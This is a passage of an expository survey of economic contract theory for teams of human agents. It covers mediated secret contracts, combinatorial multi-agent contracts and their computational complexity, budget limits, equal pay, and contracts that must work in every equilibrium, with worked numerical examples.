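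Secrecy can also make it possible to induce actions that no fixed contract could. In an example from Obara and Rahman, an agent should choose action R over L and M, and the signal is either x or y. If his colleague chooses U, the actions L, M and R lead to x with probabilities 1, 0 and 1/2. If his colleague chooses D, the probabilities are 0, 1 and 1/3. An agent who knows his colleague's choice can match R's signal probabilities by mixing L and M, choosing L half the time against U and two thirds of the time against D. If the colleague instead secretly tosses a fair coin to choose between U and D, R leads to y with probability 7/12, while L, M and any mix of them do so with probability 1/2. A large enough payment after y then makes R the agent's best choice.

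The same idea addresses the problem of who monitors a monitor. In Obara and Rahman's illustration, a restaurant owner hires someone to check the till every night. The owner sometimes secretly removes money, and pays him only if he correctly reports whether the till matches the bills, so he has to count the money to know what to report. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, works out exactly when contracts of this type can motivate a monitor whose observations are private and take effort.

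These contracts are closely related to the lotteries of Cacciamani and colleagues. *Mediated Contracts and Mechanism Design* shows that mediated contracts are a special case of a general class of mechanisms Myerson described in 1982, and that the two classes are equivalent if mediated contracts may be random.

### Trust, large payments and secrecy

The agents have to trust the lottery. In the example with the lone worker, the principal owes 2 after a lone success but nothing if she told both agents to work. She would therefore gain by claiming that she had told both to work, and an agent who doesn't know what his colleague was told cannot contradict her. In the test example, she would rather not test at all. Obara and Rahman assume a disinterested mediator or a machine whose recommendations can be verified later. They suggest that the agents could otherwise reveal the recommendations they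 received, but the agents would then need further incentives to be honest.

The lottery also requires someone who can make the rare large payments. The lone worker's prize of 2 is twice what the project earns. If no payment could exceed 1, the lottery would bring the principal no profit. Rare prizes are less attractive to risk-averse agents.

The problem is more immediate for the three partners, because the one told to stay idle expects to pay 0.6 × 132, or about 79, and would leave if he could. Obara and Rahman mention a variant in which the others pay him after a bad result. If he paid each colleague 26.4 after a good result and received 39.6 from each after a bad one, the incentives would be the same and he would expect to lose nothing from the transfers. But every partner would then need enough money to make his payments.

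Finally, the agents must not tell each other their recommendations. A worker who learns that his colleague has also been told to work knows that he cannot earn the prize, so he stops working. Obara and Rahman show the same weakness in a contract for a worker, Friday, and his monitor, Robinson. Friday is usually told to work but sometimes to stay idle, and Robinson earns his pay by correctly reporting which Friday did. Both gain if Friday reveals his instruction, because Robinson can then report it without checking and Friday can collect his pay without working. Collusion is less of a threat when two partners must balance their budget, because any money that one gains comes from the other.

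In a lasting relationship, the benefits of secrecy may outweigh its drawbacks only for a time. *Dynamic mediation and moral hazard* (Vong, 2025) analyses a worker who serves a series of short-term clients. The best mediator begins by secretly randomising between requiring effort and letting the worker shirk without penalty, but eventually switches to public communication with ordinary rewards and punishments.

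## Two agents who each choose among many tasks

The linear programs for teams with several actions need a table of every action profile, which becomes too long when each agent can choose any combination of tasks. Two agents with ten tasks each have more than a million profiles. *Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2024) instead describes the team by a reward function that an algorithm can query.

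Each agent *i* has his own list of tasks and chooses a subset Sᵢ of them to do. His cost c(Sᵢ) is the sum of the costs of those tasks. The project succeeds with probability f(S), where S is the set of all tasks the agents do, and an extra task never lowers f. Success brings a reward of 1, and the principal gives each agent a share αᵢ of it. Agent *i*'s expected payoff is αᵢ f(S) − c(Sᵢ), and the principal's is (1 − Σ αᵢ) f(S).

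In an example from Dütting and colleagues, the first agent has tasks A and B, which cost him 0.1 and 0.24. The second agent has only task C, which costs very little, say 0.001.

| Tasks | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| A | 0.4375 |
| B | 0.75 |
| C | 0.25 |
| A and B | 0.875 |
| A and C | 0.5625 |
| B and C | 1 |
| A, B and C | 1 |

The principal does best when the first agent does B and the second does C. When the first agent does B, the second agent's work on C adds 0.25 to the chance of success, so he needs a share of 0.004. When the second agent does C, doing B instead of A costs the first agent 0.14 more and raises the chance of success by 0.4375, so he needs a share of 0.32. The principal keeps the remaining 0.676.

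Although the tasks are substitutes, the first agent does less if the second stops working. C overlaps with A but not with B, so A becomes more attractive without C. With a share of 0.32, the first agent would earn 0.32 × 0.75 − 0.24 = 0 from B alone and 0.04 from A alone, so he switches to A. When agents are substitutes and only choose whether to work, one agent stopping cannot make another do less, so the algorithms for that case could safely remove agents from a team.

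A share can also be too high to get an agent to do the intended tasks. Working alone, the first agent does only A if his share is between about 0.23 and 0.45, and switches to B above that. No shares make the agents do all three tasks, because A adds nothing once they do B and C.

### Why an equilibrium always exists

The function Φ from the proof about lotteries with fixed shares carries over to agents with many tasks. If every share is positive, let

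Φ(S) = f(S) − Σ c(Sᵢ)/αᵢ.

As before, a profile that maximizes Φ is a pure Nash equilibrium, and such a profile exists because the number of profiles is finite. An agent with a share of zero does no costly tasks, so the argument still works if that agent's costly tasks are left out.

One demand query finds this equilibrium. The algorithm prices each task at its cost divided by its owner's share, and the query returns the set with the highest reward minus prices. But the principal wants the equilibrium with the highest f, which may be a different one. With shares of 0.32 and 0.004 in the example, Φ is 1 − 0.75 − 0.25 = 0 for B and C, and 0.4375 − 0.3125 = 0.125 for A alone. A alone is also an equilibrium, because C would then add only 0.125, and the second agent's share of that is less than its cost. The query returns A alone, which has the higher Φ, and the principal keeps only 0.296.

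### Critical contracts

Earlier proofs that the best contract is hard to compute needed a growing number of agents. *Sources of Complexity in Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts*, by Ezra, Feldman, Molina and Schlesinger, shows that two agents are enough and separates three causes of the difficulty. The analysis uses critical contracts, which consist of the smallest shares that support a given equilibrium.

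These smallest shares are well defined because agent *i*'s incentive constraints contain only his own share. For a fixed profile, each constraint sets a lower or an upper limit on that share, so the acceptable values form an interval. The critical contract takes the lowest value from each agent's interval. In the example, the critical contract for B and C is (0.32, 0.004). Paying more for the same tasks would only reduce the principal's profit, so the best contract is always a critical one. She could list all the critical contracts, find the best equilibrium under each and compare the profits. This is practical only if there are few critical contracts and she can find them and select the best equilibrium under each.

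With one agent whose best response is easy to compute, the only possible difficulty is the number of critical contracts. Feldman gives an example with three tasks that add 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 to the chance of success and cost 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. The agent does nothing at a share of 0 and everything at a share of 1. These two choices are equally good for him at a share of 0.6, but there he prefers to do just the first two tasks. The algorithm then repeats this step between nothing and the first two tasks, and between those two and all three. It finds the critical shares 1/3, 1/2 and 4/5, at which the principal keeps 0.2, 0.25 and 0.2. The method works because a higher share never lowers the reward. With two agents, one contract may pay the first agent more and the second agent less than another, so there is no single direction in which to search.

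The table shows which difficulty arises for which rewards. "Few" means the number grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of tasks. The negative results hold even for two agents, and the positive ones hold for any fixed number of agents.

| Rewards | Number of critical contracts | Finding them | Selecting the best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complements (supermodular) | Can be enormous | Easy if there are few | Easy |
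| Networks of links with different values (weighted matroid rank) | Few | Easy | Hard |
| Gross substitutes, in specially built cases | Few | Hard | Easy |
| Networks of links with equal values (unweighted matroid rank) | Few | Easy | Easy |

### Complements: too many critical contracts

When tasks are complements, the best equilibrium is easy to find. An algorithm starts from the profile in which the agents do every task. It then replaces each agent's tasks with his best response to the others, choosing the largest set if several are equally good, and repeats this until nothing changes. Dropping a task never makes another task more attractive, so the profile can only shrink, and the process ends after at most as many rounds as there are tasks. The final profile includes every task done in any other equilibrium, so it has the highest reward.

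When each agent in the pair of complements from the first section gets a quarter of the reward, the procedure starts with both working and stops there. A demand query would have returned the equilibrium in which both are idle, because Φ is 0 there and −0.16 when both work.

The obstacle is the number of critical contracts. If the principal raises one share and keeps the other fixed, the largest equilibrium only gains tasks, so it changes at most once per task. But if she raises one share while lowering the other, the agents may go through a huge number of different task sets while the total share she pays stays the same.

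*Sources of Complexity in Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* uses this to encode Subset Sum, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether some of the whole numbers on a list add up exactly to a target. For example, the list might be 2, 3 and 4 and the target 7. For each number, the first agent has a task that stands for including it, and the second agent has a task that stands for excluding it. A parameter τ runs from 0 to 1 as the first agent's share rises slightly and the second agent's falls. For the number 2, the second agent does his task if τ is at most 1/3, the first agent does his if τ is at least 2/3, and neither does his task if τ is in between.

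The next number splits each of the two outer thirds in the same way, and the last number splits the remaining pieces again. For example, when τ is between 8/27 and 9/27, the agents exclude 2 and include 3 and 4. Three numbers give eight separate intervals, one for each subset, and *k* numbers give 2ᵏ.

For this to work, the share at which an agent takes up a task must depend on the choices for earlier numbers. With one fixed threshold per task, there would be only about k² combinations. The reward function creates this dependence by making an early inclusion raise the value of later exclusions, and vice versa. Since both agents share the same reward, later choices would normally affect earlier ones too. The construction therefore connects the tasks through pairs of intermediate tasks, which make that effect negligible. It needs about k² tasks, so with *m* tasks the number of critical contracts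 can grow exponentially in √m.

Two further tasks check the sum. In units where rewards can exceed 1, let each cost 4.98. If the included numbers exceed the target by *d*, the second agent's check adds 10 + d to the reward and the first agent's adds 10 − d. Both agents do their checks only if their shares add up to at least

4.98/(10 + d) + 4.98/(10 − d).

This is 0.996 when *d* is 0 and at least 1.006 when *d* is any other whole number. The principal can therefore afford both checks only if the sum is exactly right, as it is for 3 and 4. The remaining tasks make a successful check very valuable and everything else worthless, so she can make a profit only if Subset Sum has a solution. An algorithm that guaranteed any fraction of the best profit, however small, would have to find a profitable contract whenever one exists. It would therefore solve Subset Sum, which no deterministic polynomial-time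 algorithm can do unless P = NP.

This result concerns ratios, and in the hard cases the principal keeps less than a billionth of the reward even if a solution exists. For a fixed number of agents, she can get within any chosen absolute amount of the best profit by trying a fine grid of shares.

If there are few critical contracts, an algorithm can find the exact optimum, even for large teams. It works because higher shares never remove tasks from the largest equilibrium. Starting from no pay, the algorithm repeatedly finds the cheapest contract that yields a higher reward than the last one. This gives every combination of total pay and reward worth considering.

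### Networks of links: too many equilibria

Suppose each task builds a link between two sites, and each link has a value. A link that closes a loop connects nothing new, so a set of links is worth the total value of its most valuable loop-free subset. Three links that form a triangle and have values of 5, 4 and 3 are together worth 9. This reward is a weighted matroid rank function, where a matroid is a general rule for which sets contain nothing redundant.

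Such rewards have few critical contracts. Removing a link lowers the reward by the link's full value or, if another link replaces it, by the difference between their values. Each critical share is therefore zero or a simple ratio of costs to values. With *m* tasks, there are on the order of m² candidates for each agent's share and m⁴ for a pair of shares.

There are many more equilibria. If either agent could build a link, there can be one equilibrium in which the first agent builds it and another in which the second does, because neither has a reason to build a link that the other is building. With 20 such links, there can be more than a million equilibria under the same contract. They may differ in reward because who builds one link can affect which other links the agents build.

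*Sources of Complexity in Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* uses these choices to represent another hard problem, that of colouring items red or blue so that as many given triples as possible contain both colours. The first agent builds red links and the second builds blue ones. Either can connect an item to the centre, and the item takes that agent's colour. Each triple also has a red site and a blue site. The red agent can connect the red site to a red item in the triple with a link worth 24. If the triple has no red item, the blue agent connects the red site directly to the centre with a link worth 16. The same holds for the blue site with the colours reversed. A triple therefore adds at most 48 to the reward if it contains both colours and at most 40 if it contains only one.

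Incentives prevent the agents from getting the higher reward with the wrong colours. Suppose the blue agent connected a blue site to a red item. The red agent could then drop his link from that item to the centre and build a direct link from the blue site to the centre instead. The first link is worth 32 and costs 6, while the second is worth 16 and costs 1. With a share of 1/4, he would lose 4 in pay and save 5 in cost. Two large, separate links make shares of 1/4 best for the principal, so she knows the right contract and the only difficulty is selecting the equilibrium.

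Therefore, no polynomial-time approximation scheme exists for two agents unless P = NP. The loss in this construction is small, however, because each additional triple with both colours adds only 4 to the principal's profit, which exceeds 1,000 per triple in the problem. The proof rules out only guarantees within about 0.02% of the best profit.

This difficulty does not arise if all links have the same value. When that value is 1, an agent builds a link only if it costs no more than his share. The algorithm goes through these links in order of increasing cost and adds each one unless it would close a loop. This produces an equilibrium with the highest possible reward. For a fixed number of agents, trying all candidate shares then gives the exact best contract.

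### Gross substitutes: a contract that is hard to find

Suppose a buyer pays a price for each task and chooses the set for which the reward minus the total price is highest. Rewards are gross substitutes if raising some prices never makes him drop a task whose price has stayed the same. The example with tasks A, B and C doesn't meet this condition. When their prices are 0.30, 0.73 and 0.05 respectively, the buyer chooses B and C, but if the price of C rises to 1, he switches from B to A. The network rewards above meet the condition.

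Under gross substitutes, an agent never needs to do less because his colleagues do less. But paying one agent more can still make the other drop tasks, so a slightly more generous contract may greatly reduce the reward. This cannot happen with one agent, or with complements, if the agents play the principal's preferred equilibrium.

The hard cases for search are built on this. The first agent has 65 tasks and the second has two. A hidden set of 32 of the first agent's tasks determines which contract is best. The first agent's best share is always 1/3, while the second agent's lies between 1/1026 and 1/1025 and is different for every possible hidden set. At the right share, the second agent is indifferent between doing either of his tasks and doing both. The slightest change in his share breaks this tie and eliminates the profitable equilibrium.

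There are about 9 × 10¹⁷ possible hidden sets. A value query gives an unusual answer for at most 33 of them. Even a query that returns all the best equilibria under a chosen contract gives an unusual answer for at most one. An algorithm therefore needs more than 10¹⁶ queries to secure 63/64 of the best profit with probability 2/3, even though the number of critical contracts grows only in proportion to the number of tasks. This limit doesn't depend on whether P = NP, because the obstacle is missing information. The principal can still earn about 92% of the best profit in this case without finding the hidden set, by paying only the second agent.

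### What can still be computed

For submodular rewards, Dütting and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that uses value and demand queries to achieve a constant fraction of the best profit, for any number of agents and tasks. The guarantee holds in every equilibrium of the contract the algorithm finds. Value queries alone are enough for gross substitutes, a special case of submodular rewards.

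The algorithm compares two kinds of contract. One pays a single agent. With only one agent, Dütting and colleagues can come within any chosen percentage of the best profit for every reward function. The other kind is meant for projects where no agent's tasks produce much of the reward on their own. It extends the square-root prices used for agents who only choose whether to work, by looking for tasks that give a high value of

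f(S) − γ Σ √c(Sᵢ),

where γ is a positive constant. The price now depends on everything an agent does. One task with a cost of 0.01 has a price of 0.1γ, while four such tasks have a price of 0.2γ if one agent does them all and 0.4γ if four agents do one each. An ordinary demand query cannot handle prices of this kind, so the algorithm finds an approximate solution.

They also compare the principal's highest possible profit with the first-best surplus. If rewards are subadditive and there are *m* tasks in total, the principal can always earn at least 1/*m* of that surplus, which is 5% with 20 tasks.

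Computing a good contract for subadditive rewards is harder. For *n* agents, *Sources of Complexity in Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* gives an algorithm that achieves a fraction of order 1/√n of the best profit, which matches the known limit for agents who only choose whether to work. The algorithm first tries contracts that pay one agent. It then divides the agents arbitrarily into groups of about √n and, for each group, tries a contract that gives every member a share of about 1/(4√n) of the reward, so the group gets at most a quarter in total.

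To see why this works, suppose first that no agent gets more than half the reward in the best contract. Each agent's costs under that contract are at most his share times what his tasks would produce alone. If some agent's tasks would produce a lot alone, paying only him is good enough. If none would, total costs are small and the low uniform share covers them. The groups' separate rewards add up to at least the whole team's reward, so one of the roughly √n groups produces at least a fraction of order 1/√n of the team's reward. A similar argument covers the case where one agent gets more than half.

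The proven fraction is only 1/(8000√n), so the result is mainly useful for showing how the guarantee changes with team size. It also implies that, for subadditive rewards, the best coarse correlated equilibrium can be worth at most order √n times as much to the principal as the best pure one, which closes the gap left by earlier work on lotteries.

### When the principal has a budget

A company may have to reserve part of its equity for investors, which limits the total share it can promise to employees. Feldman, Gal-Tzur and colleagues (2025), in *One Action Too Many*, show that such a budget limit can make even a rough approximation impossible for submodular rewards. In their construction, one agent has two tasks and every other agent has one.

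Suppose the principal can give away at most half the reward. The agents are 100 helpers with one task each and a specialist with a good task and a bad task. The good task raises the chance of success by 0.5 and costs just under 0.25, so the specialist needs almost the whole budget to break even on it. The bad task normally adds 0.0002 and costs 0.000075. At the same share, it earns him about 0.000025 after its cost, so he prefers it to the good task.

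The one exception is when a particular hidden team of 50 helpers works and the others don't. The bad task then adds only 0.00015, which doesn't cover its cost, so the specialist is willing to do the good task. The helpers' costs are low enough for the rest of the budget to pay 50 of them, but no more. If the principal picks the right 50, the project succeeds about half the time and she keeps about 0.25. Under any other contract within the budget, the chance of success is at most 0.0052, and the construction can make this number as small as one likes.

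There are about 10²⁹ possible teams of 50, and each value query rules out very few of them. Demand queries don't help, because 12 value queries are enough to answer any one of them. The same impossibility holds if the principal wants to maximize the chance of success or the total surplus instead of her profit.

The difficulty depends on a strict budget. If the principal could give away 0.5001 of the reward instead of 0.5, she could pay that share to the specialist alone. He would then earn about 0.00005 from the good task and 0.000025 from the bad one, so he would choose the good task without any helpers.

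The impossibility result also requires all three features of the example: a budget, an agent with more than one task, and submodular rewards that are not gross substitutes. Feldman and colleagues show that if any one is missing, a constant-factor approximation of the best profit is possible. With gross substitutes, for instance, other agents' work alone could not make the specialist willing to do the good task. For additive rewards, their algorithm comes within any chosen percentage of the best profit under any budget.

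## Pay that must work in every equilibrium

Most of the profits calculated so far assume that when a contract has several equilibria, the agents play the one the principal prefers. Economists call this standard assumption partial implementation. Under full, or unique, implementation, the principal instead looks for pay that makes the action profile she wants the only equilibrium. When the agents' actions are complements, this can lead her to pay identical agents very different amounts.

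### Two workers who might both slack

Suppose two agents can each work at a cost of 0.1. The project succeeds with probability 0.2 if neither works, 0.4 if one does and 0.9 if both do, and success is worth 1. If one agent works, the other adds 0.5 to the chance of success by working too, so he needs a share of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. A principal who trusts the agents to coordinate gives each of them this share and keeps 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 in expectation.

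Under the same shares, both agents slacking is also an equilibrium. An agent who worked while the other slacked would add only 0.2 to the chance of success, which is worth 0.04 to him, and his effort would cost him 0.1. If both slack, the principal keeps 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, less than the 0.2 she could have earned by promising nothing.

To rule this out, the principal must make at least one agent willing to work even if his colleague doesn't, which requires a share of just over 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. That agent then works whatever he expects his colleague to do, because his work adds even more if the colleague also works. The colleague can foresee this, so a share of just over 0.2 is enough for him. Both agents working is then the only equilibrium, but the principal keeps only about 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27.

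The two agents are identical and do the same work, yet one nets 0.35 and the other 0.08. With equal shares, each would need just over 0.5, and nothing would be left for the principal.

### Ranking the agents

Winter (2003), in *Incentives and Discrimination*, proved that this inequality is a general feature of teams of complements, and experimenters have since tested the idea in the laboratory. In his main model, each of *n* agents has one task, and the project succeeds only if every task does. A task succeeds for certain if its agent works and with probability *q* if he doesn't. If *k* of his colleagues work, an agent who bears a cost of *c* is willing to work for a payment on success of

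c / (qⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹ (1 − q)).

The payment an agent needs in order to work falls as more colleagues work. The cheapest contract that makes everyone working the only equilibrium therefore ranks the agents in some order. It pays the first enough to work when nobody else does, the second enough to work when only the first does, and so on. With three agents, an effort cost of 1 and q = 1/2, the payments are slightly more than 8, 4 and 2. If the principal could rely on the agents to play the best equilibrium, she would pay each of them 2.

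No cheaper contract works. If everyone slacks, at least one agent must want to start working, which requires a payment of at least 8. When only he works, he doesn't want to stop, so this profile is an equilibrium unless a second agent wants to join him, which requires a payment of at least 4. By the same argument, the third agent needs a payment of at least 2.

Among identical agents, it doesn't matter who receives the largest payment, but if costs differ even slightly, it should go to the agent with the lowest cost. Winter (2024), in lecture slides also titled *Incentives and Discrimination*, gives the three agents costs of 1, 1.00001 and 1.00002. The best payments are then 8, 4.00004 and 2.00004, so a 0.002% difference in cost determines which of two agents earns about four times as much as the other.

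Winter shows that, for identical agents, the best contract pays everyone a different amount exactly when each additional worker adds more than the one before. Equal pay is best exactly when the last worker adds no more than any earlier one, which is always true of substitutes. Suppose that the first worker raises the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.7, the second raises it to 0.9, and effort costs each of them 0.02. An agent needs a share of 0.1 to work if the other works, but only 0.04 if the other doesn't. So if each gets just over 0.1, both work whatever they expect the other to do.

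*Incentives and discrimination* (Hatakeyama, 2025) extends both results to agents who contribute different amounts. With substitutes, the smallest share that makes an agent work when all the others work is also enough when some of them shirk, so unique implementation costs almost nothing extra. With complements, the principal needs to rank the agents.

### Divide and conquer

The same pattern appears when no action is hidden. *Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) analyses a principal who trades with many agents when each agent's gain depends on how much the others trade. One application is exclusive dealing, where an established firm pays buyers to promise not to buy from a rival, and the rival enters the market only if enough buyers remain free to buy from it.

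Suppose there are three buyers, the rival will enter only if at least two stay free, and its entry would save each free buyer 1. If two buyers have signed, the third loses nothing by signing, because the rival stays out anyway. All three signing for no payment is therefore an equilibrium, but so is nobody signing. The firm can rule out the second equilibrium by offering two buyers just over 1 each and the third almost nothing. The first two sign whatever the others do, which keeps the rival out, so the third signs for the small payment.

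Economists call such offers "divide and conquer". Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, examines what changes when the principal cannot steer the agents to her preferred equilibrium, or cannot offer them different terms. The effect depends on whether an agent becomes more eager to trade when others trade more (complements) or less eager (substitutes). In the example, banning different terms would raise the firm's bill from just over 2 to just over 3.

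Divide and conquer depends on the agents seeing each other's offers. In the team example, the agent with a share of 0.2 works because he knows that his colleague has more than 0.5. If the offers were secret, the principal would be tempted to offer the colleague 0.2 as well, because the colleague expects his partner to work anyway. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, find that divide-and-conquer offers cannot arise in equilibrium when offers are private and an agent who receives an unexpected offer does not change his beliefs about the others' offers.

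However, secrecy can help a principal who can commit to a random draw. Suppose she secretly tosses a coin and gives the first agent just over 0.5 after heads and just over 0.2 after tails. The second agent knows that the first will work after heads. His own work therefore adds at least 0.35 on average, so a share of just over 0.286 is enough to make him work. Because he always works, the first agent also works after tails. The shares total 0.636 on average instead of 0.7, and the principal's profit rises from 0.27 to about 0.33. *Robust Contracting with Career Concerns* (2025) applies random bonuses to a single worker whose career depends on how hard the market expects him to work. Those expectations can also be self-fulfilling, and randomising bonuses lowers the cost of ruling out bad expectations.

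### When equal pay is best, and what it costs otherwise

Some agents who differ in productivity should receive the same pay, even though identical agents should not. Hoffman, Kambhampati and Kaplan (2023) identify which ones in *Pay Equality Among Heterogeneous Agents*. In their example, two agents each have an effort cost of 1, and both tasks must succeed. Without effort, the first agent's task succeeds with probability 1/2 and the second's with probability 2/3. The first agent's effort is therefore more productive, and the principal ranks him first. If the second agent slacks, the first raises the chance of joint success from 1/3 to 2/3 by working, so he needs a bonus of 3. Once the first works, the second raises it from 2/3 to 1 and also needs 3. A principal who assumed the agents would play the best equilibrium would pay them 2 and 3.

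Hoffman and colleagues apply this to American professional basketball, where salaries vary widely but every player on a team receives the same playoff bonus. In the 2021–22 season, each player on the winning team received $371,233. They calculate the pattern of abilities that would make equal bonuses optimal. With two fitted parameters, this pattern closely matches the median productivity of players ranked from best to worst on their teams. The match is at most suggestive, because many steeply declining patterns would look similar and a norm of sharing prizes equally would produce the same bonuses.

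A firm may also be able to change how one agent's work depends on another's. In an example from Hatakeyama, Alice and Bob must produce an analysis and a report. If each takes one task, the work of one is useless without the other's, so no bonus would persuade either to work if they expected the other not to. If each does half of both tasks, the chance of success is 50% when one works and 100% when both do, and a bonus of just over twice the effort cost is enough for each. Hatakeyama proves that a firm free to choose the technology does best when each successive worker raises the chance of success by the same amount, and that it then pays everyone equally.

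In the example with success rates of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, raising the success rate when only one agent works from 0.4 to 0.55 would increase the principal's guaranteed profit from 0.27 to about 0.39. A principal who relied on the best equilibrium would prefer to lower that rate. If it fell to 0.2, each agent would need a share of only 0.143 to work when the other does, and the principal's profit would be 0.64. The principal's choice of standard therefore affects how she should divide the work as well as what she should pay.

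Equal pay can lower the principal's expected profit even when she can count on the best equilibrium. *Equal-Pay Contracts* (Feldman, Gal-Tzur and colleagues, 2026) lets her leave agents out but requires her to give everyone she pays the same share of the reward. Suppose a specialist adds 0.4 to the chance of success and needs a share of 0.25 to work, while 25 helpers add 0.016 each and need a share of 0.01 each. With unequal shares, she hires them all for half the reward and keeps 0.4 of it in expectation. With equal shares, she does best by hiring only the specialist or only the helpers, and keeps 0.3 either way.

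For XOS rewards, which include additive and submodular ones, the best profit with unequal shares is at most of order log *n*/log log *n* times the best profit with equal shares. To prove this, Feldman and colleagues sort the agents by their shares in the best contract and divide them into groups with similar enough shares that the principal can afford to pay everyone in a group the same share. The most productive group then earns her a sizable part of the original profit, and the number of groups determines the bound. The bound grows so slowly that, ignoring constants, equal pay could reduce her profit by a factor of 10 only in a team of about ten billion. But no bound of smaller order holds, even for additive rewards and agents who only choose whether to work.

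For subadditive rewards, the loss can be of order √*n*, and *Sources of Complexity in Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* proves that it is never of a higher order. Equal pay also makes computation easier when rewards are additive, since a polynomial-time algorithm finds the best equal-pay contract exactly, while finding the best unequal one is NP-hard.

### Doubling the shares

When each agent has several tasks, substitutes can also have bad equilibria. In the earlier example with tasks A, B and C, the best contract also has an equilibrium in which the first agent does only A, which cuts the principal's profit from 0.676 to 0.296. The principal can prevent this by raising the second agent's share from 0.004 to just over 0.008 and the first agent's share to slightly more than 0.32. The second agent then does C even if the first does A, so the first always prefers B, and the principal keeps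 about 0.672.

In a larger project, finding such a cheap correction could require checking a huge number of equilibria. The doubling lemma of Dütting and colleagues gives a correction that works for all submodular rewards. Let S be the set of tasks done in an equilibrium of some contract. If the principal slightly more than doubles every share, every equilibrium T of the new contract satisfies

f(T) ≥ ½ f(S).

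The proof is short when each agent has one task. Take an agent *i* who works in S but not in T. He was willing to work in S for a share of αᵢ, so his contribution to S is at least cᵢ/αᵢ. He stays idle in T although his share is more than 2αᵢ, so he would add at most cᵢ/(2αᵢ) to T, which is at most half of what he contributes to S.

Now add this up over all such agents. Under submodular rewards, the amounts they would add to T one at a time sum to at least what they would add together, f(S ∪ T) − f(T). Their contributions to S sum to at most f(S). Since extra work never lowers the reward,

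f(S) − f(T) ≤ f(S ∪ T) − f(T) ≤ ½ f(S),

which rearranges to the result. In other words, if an equilibrium of the new contract had a very low reward, some absent agent would have so much to add that the doubled share would bring him in.

When agents have several tasks each, Dütting and colleagues make the same comparison between each agent's tasks in S and in T. The proof requires only that no agent in S gains by dropping some of his tasks, a condition they call subset stability. It doesn't matter whether agents in S would gain by taking on extra tasks. The lemma is useful for algorithms because, under submodular rewards, subset stability still holds after the principal removes agents from the team.

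The small amount added on top of doubling is needed only for agents who do free tasks without a share and might stop at any time. Exact doubling is enough if everyone who works has a positive share, as Feldman and colleagues note. Doubling also keeps equal shares equal, so for submodular rewards a principal can combine equal pay with protection against bad equilibria.

Doubling the shares leaves the principal something only if they originally total less than half the reward. In the example with A, B and C, doubling would leave the principal 0.352, far less than the targeted correction would. When no single agent dominates the project, the algorithm of Dütting and colleagues therefore searches for valuable tasks that it can support with at most a quarter of the reward. The principal then still keeps about half after the shares are doubled.

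### Agents who learn, and rewards for which doubling fails

The lemma still assumes that the agents reach a pure Nash equilibrium. If they instead follow common rules for learning from experience, each does about as well in the long run as he would have with any single fixed action, so their play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria.

Dütting and colleagues extend the guarantee to all of these. If the principal multiplies the shares by slightly more than γ, where γ > 1, the expected reward in every coarse correlated equilibrium is at least

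½ (1 − 1/γ) f(S).

With γ = 2, this is a quarter of the original reward instead of a half. The proof considers an agent who commits to doing his part of S regardless of the lottery's outcome. If F is the lottery's expected reward, the agents' parts of S would add, in total, at least f(S) − F to what the others are doing. The costs of these parts, each divided by the agent's new share, sum to at most f(S)/γ. The agents' contributions under the lottery sum to at most F. If no agent gains from such a commitment, then f(S) − F − f(S)/γ ≤ F, which gives the bound.

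The resulting robustness theorem shows that any contract with a pure equilibrium can be converted into a new contract that earns the principal a constant fraction of the original profit in every coarse correlated equilibrium. Combined with the earlier result on lotteries with fixed shares, this gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding a contract whose worst coarse correlated equilibrium earns at least a constant fraction of what any contract earns in its best. The principal then doesn't need to predict how the agents will end up playing, only that each will learn to do about as well as it could have by always taking the same action.

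This fails for XOS rewards. In an example from Dütting and colleagues, written here for 100 agents, the project succeeds with probability 0.02 if one agent works, and with probability 0.01 times the number of workers if two or more do. Working costs each agent 0.00005. If each agent gets a share of 0.005, there is an equilibrium in which everyone works, and the principal keeps 0.5. But if only one agent works, a second would add nothing, so no share would persuade another agent to join. Every contract therefore has an equilibrium with at most one worker, in which the principal earns at most 0.02.

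The 99 absent agents would together add 0.98 to the chance of success, but none of them would add anything alone. This can't happen with submodular rewards, and the doubling lemma relies on that. Ranking the agents doesn't help either, because it works only if each agent who joins makes some difference. For subadditive rewards, including XOS, Dütting and colleagues can guarantee at most a fraction of order 1/(*nm*) of the first-best surplus in every equilibrium, where *n* is the number of agents and *m* is the total number of tasks.

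### How much insurance to buy

There is a good argument for trusting the best equilibrium when agents only choose whether to work. At the smallest share that supports the team the principal wants, each member nets exactly what he would get by shirking while all the others work. If extra work never lowers the chance of success, he could not do better with fewer members working, whether or not he was one of them. Joint work is therefore the best outcome for every agent, and a team that can talk should be able to reach it. Winter finds that if groups of agents can change their actions together, the small equal payments are optimal even when efforts are complements.

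The argument fails in the earlier example of two offices that share a records system, because both offices prefer to keep the old software. If they talked, they would settle on the equilibrium the principal doesn't want. She cannot rule it out by raising their shares, because an office that switched alone would ruin the system.

Even agents who prefer joint work may doubt that their colleagues will work. In the example with two workers, an agent with a share of exactly 0.2 is willing to work only if he is certain that his colleague will. If both shares are equal and larger, he needs less certainty.

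| Share for each agent | Chance of a working colleague needed to make work worthwhile | Principal's profit if both work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 100% | 0.54 |
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.45 |
| 0.30 | 44% | 0.36 |
| 0.35 | 29% | 0.27 |

Equal shares of 0.35 cost the principal as much as the ranking with 0.5 and 0.2, but they don't rule out both agents slacking. Unequal pay is therefore better if she wants to rule that out. If she only wants to reassure agents who already expect cooperation, equal shares of 0.25 or 0.30 may be enough.

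The principal may also be able to have the agents act in turn. Suppose the second agent sees whether the first worked and has a share of just over 0.2, so he works only if the first did. If the first agent slacks, the second does too, and the chance of success falls from 0.9 to 0.2. A share of just over 0.1/0.7 = 0.143 is therefore enough to make the first agent work. If both agents look ahead, both work and the principal keeps about 0.59, more than the 0.54 she gets when they act at the same time and she can count on the best equilibrium. Winter also finds that sequential work makes unique implementation cheaper, although it requires agents who can observe what the principal cannot.

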